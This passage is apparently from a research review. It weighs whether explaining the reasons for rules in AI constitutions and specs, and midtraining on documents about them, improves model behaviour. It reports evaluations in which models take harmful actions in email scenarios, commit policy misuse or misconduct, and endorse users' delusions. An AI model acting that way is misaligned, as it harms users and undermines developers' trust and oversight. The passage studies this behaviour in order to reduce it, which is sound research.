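Their explanation shows why we can't attribute the difference to framing. Most of the negative principles near the top concerned cautious content and cultural sensitivity, while most of the positive ones near the bottom concerned ethics, rights or the good of humanity, so topic, abstractness and framing varied together. Two researchers labeled the framing of existing principles by hand, and the training experiment didn't compare a positive and a negative version of the same principle. The example with "reliable" and "unreliable" shows that such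 pairs are possible for some principles, so a better experiment could compare them.

### Other reasons, models and training methods

If explanations help in general, they should help with other rules and in other training pipelines. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, about gaming evaluations, honesty, cheese, avoiding harm and favoring America. One version gave no reasons. In another, the stated reason was that the model's constitution assigned the rules. The third derived the first four rules from loyalty to America.

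When the researchers asked each model why it had chosen an option, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with explained rules cited benefits to America. This is a useful manipulation check because it shows that the models learned the reasons they were given.

But the reasons made little difference to behavior. The three models performed similarly on tests of misalignment, honesty and general ability. One small sign in favor of explanations came from tests like the email scenarios. The models trained on bare and assigned rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, while the model trained on explained rules took them about as often.

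With one full training run per constitution, a real difference of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. The three texts also differ in more than their reasons. The explained version is about four times as long as the bare one and includes a separate justification for each of twelve cheeses. The assigned version differs from the bare one in its reason for following the rules, but it also adds a list of specific requirements under every rule. If those requirements helped and the appeal to authority did harm, the two effects could have canceled out.

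The particular reason may matter even more. The explained constitution's main reason for avoiding harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. This gives a model less reason to protect someone when America's reputation is not at stake. Li and colleagues' specs explained the values behind the rules more directly. Different reasons could have different effects, as with the airline's reasons for its weather rule, so the average effect of "giving a reason" may not be useful. The two studies also used different models, rules and training methods, so we can't tell which of these differences made their results disagree.

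The topic of the documents is another possible explanation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with three models about the size of o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, another on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then had the same training in reasoning.

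On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the first two usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On one set of difficult moral tradeoffs, the model that had learned from bad examples did best. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making AI alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. When the three models were tested as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

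These documents were fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a spec, and OpenAI left out safety training, so the results don't refute Li and colleagues. But they show the need for a control with the same topic and a different lesson. If documents with opposite lessons can produce similar improvements, then a model improving after it is given explanations doesn't prove that the explanations caused the improvement.

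Baines and colleagues found further limits on midtraining. In one experiment, documents about their trading charter made a Gemma model follow the charter 34 points more often than a control model after supervised fine-tuning on examples. When they used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, and the model answered without written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points. In another experiment, they trained models on documents about an invented programming language, then fine-tuned them on examples that used four of its rules. During fine-tuning, the models became less likely to use four other rules that had appeared only in the documents.

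They also used Li and colleagues' method but made 2% of Qwen2.5's fine-tuning examples contradict the spec. Misconduct by the midtrained model rose from 6% to 31%, still far below the 65% they measured without midtraining. With 20% contradictory examples, the midtrained model was as bad as the original, so an explained spec offers limited protection if the examples contradict it.

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team (2026) tried a similar approach on Gemini 3 Flash, a more capable commercial model. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed desirable traits helped on all of the team's alignment tests, and midtraining on documents about the traits helped on most. The early midtrained models could list the traits before they reliably showed them, which is again a gap between stating a principle and acting on it.

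The team suspects that explanations were important. Documents based on a short list of traits tended to force the traits into situations where they didn't belong. The list that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them. Fine-tuning on many conversations in which the assistant asked for clarification made the model ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?" This is consistent with explanations helping, since a model that had learned when clarifying questions are useful shouldn't ask one there. But the team didn't test the explanations separately, and the better datasets differed from the worse ones in several other ways.

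The team did test another plausible explanation. One version of the model was too willing to endorse users' delusions, possibly because many of its training conversations began by validating the user's emotions. The team removed those conversations and retrained the model. Emotionally validating openings fell from 26% to 20% of replies, but the model endorsed delusions about as often as before. The change in openings was small, so they could still have some effect, but the test didn't support the explanation.

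### Which premises stand

A writer can add reasons while keeping the rules and the total length fixed, as Li and colleagues did, but the comparison version then needs other text of the same length. The effect of reasons can therefore be measured only relative to that text, which so far has been subrules.

There is reasonable evidence from two Qwen models that explanations reduce misconduct in new situations, because the email tests were very different from the single-turn training conversations. However, this evidence comes from only one explained spec. Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why" also suggests that explanations help, but it added statements of values to the training data, so the reasons were not the only change.

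There is not yet good evidence that the benefit of explaining reasons extends across rules, models and training methods. Khursheed and colleagues' result counts against a large, universal effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

It is least clear whether the reasons themselves produce the benefit. Length alone probably doesn't explain the results, since explanations reduced policy misuse more than subrules of the same length, but the extra discussion of the topic still could. To test this, researchers could write several explained specs and pair each with a spec of the same length that describes the same harms and temptations without presenting them as reasons for the rules. If models trained on the explained specs still behaved better, it would be much harder to attribute the improvement to topic or length.

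A developer with a bare list of rules has good reason to add explanations and test the result. There is much less evidence for deleting detailed rules to make room for explanations, because the subrules also reduced misconduct and none of these studies tested replacing them with explanations in a spec that has both.
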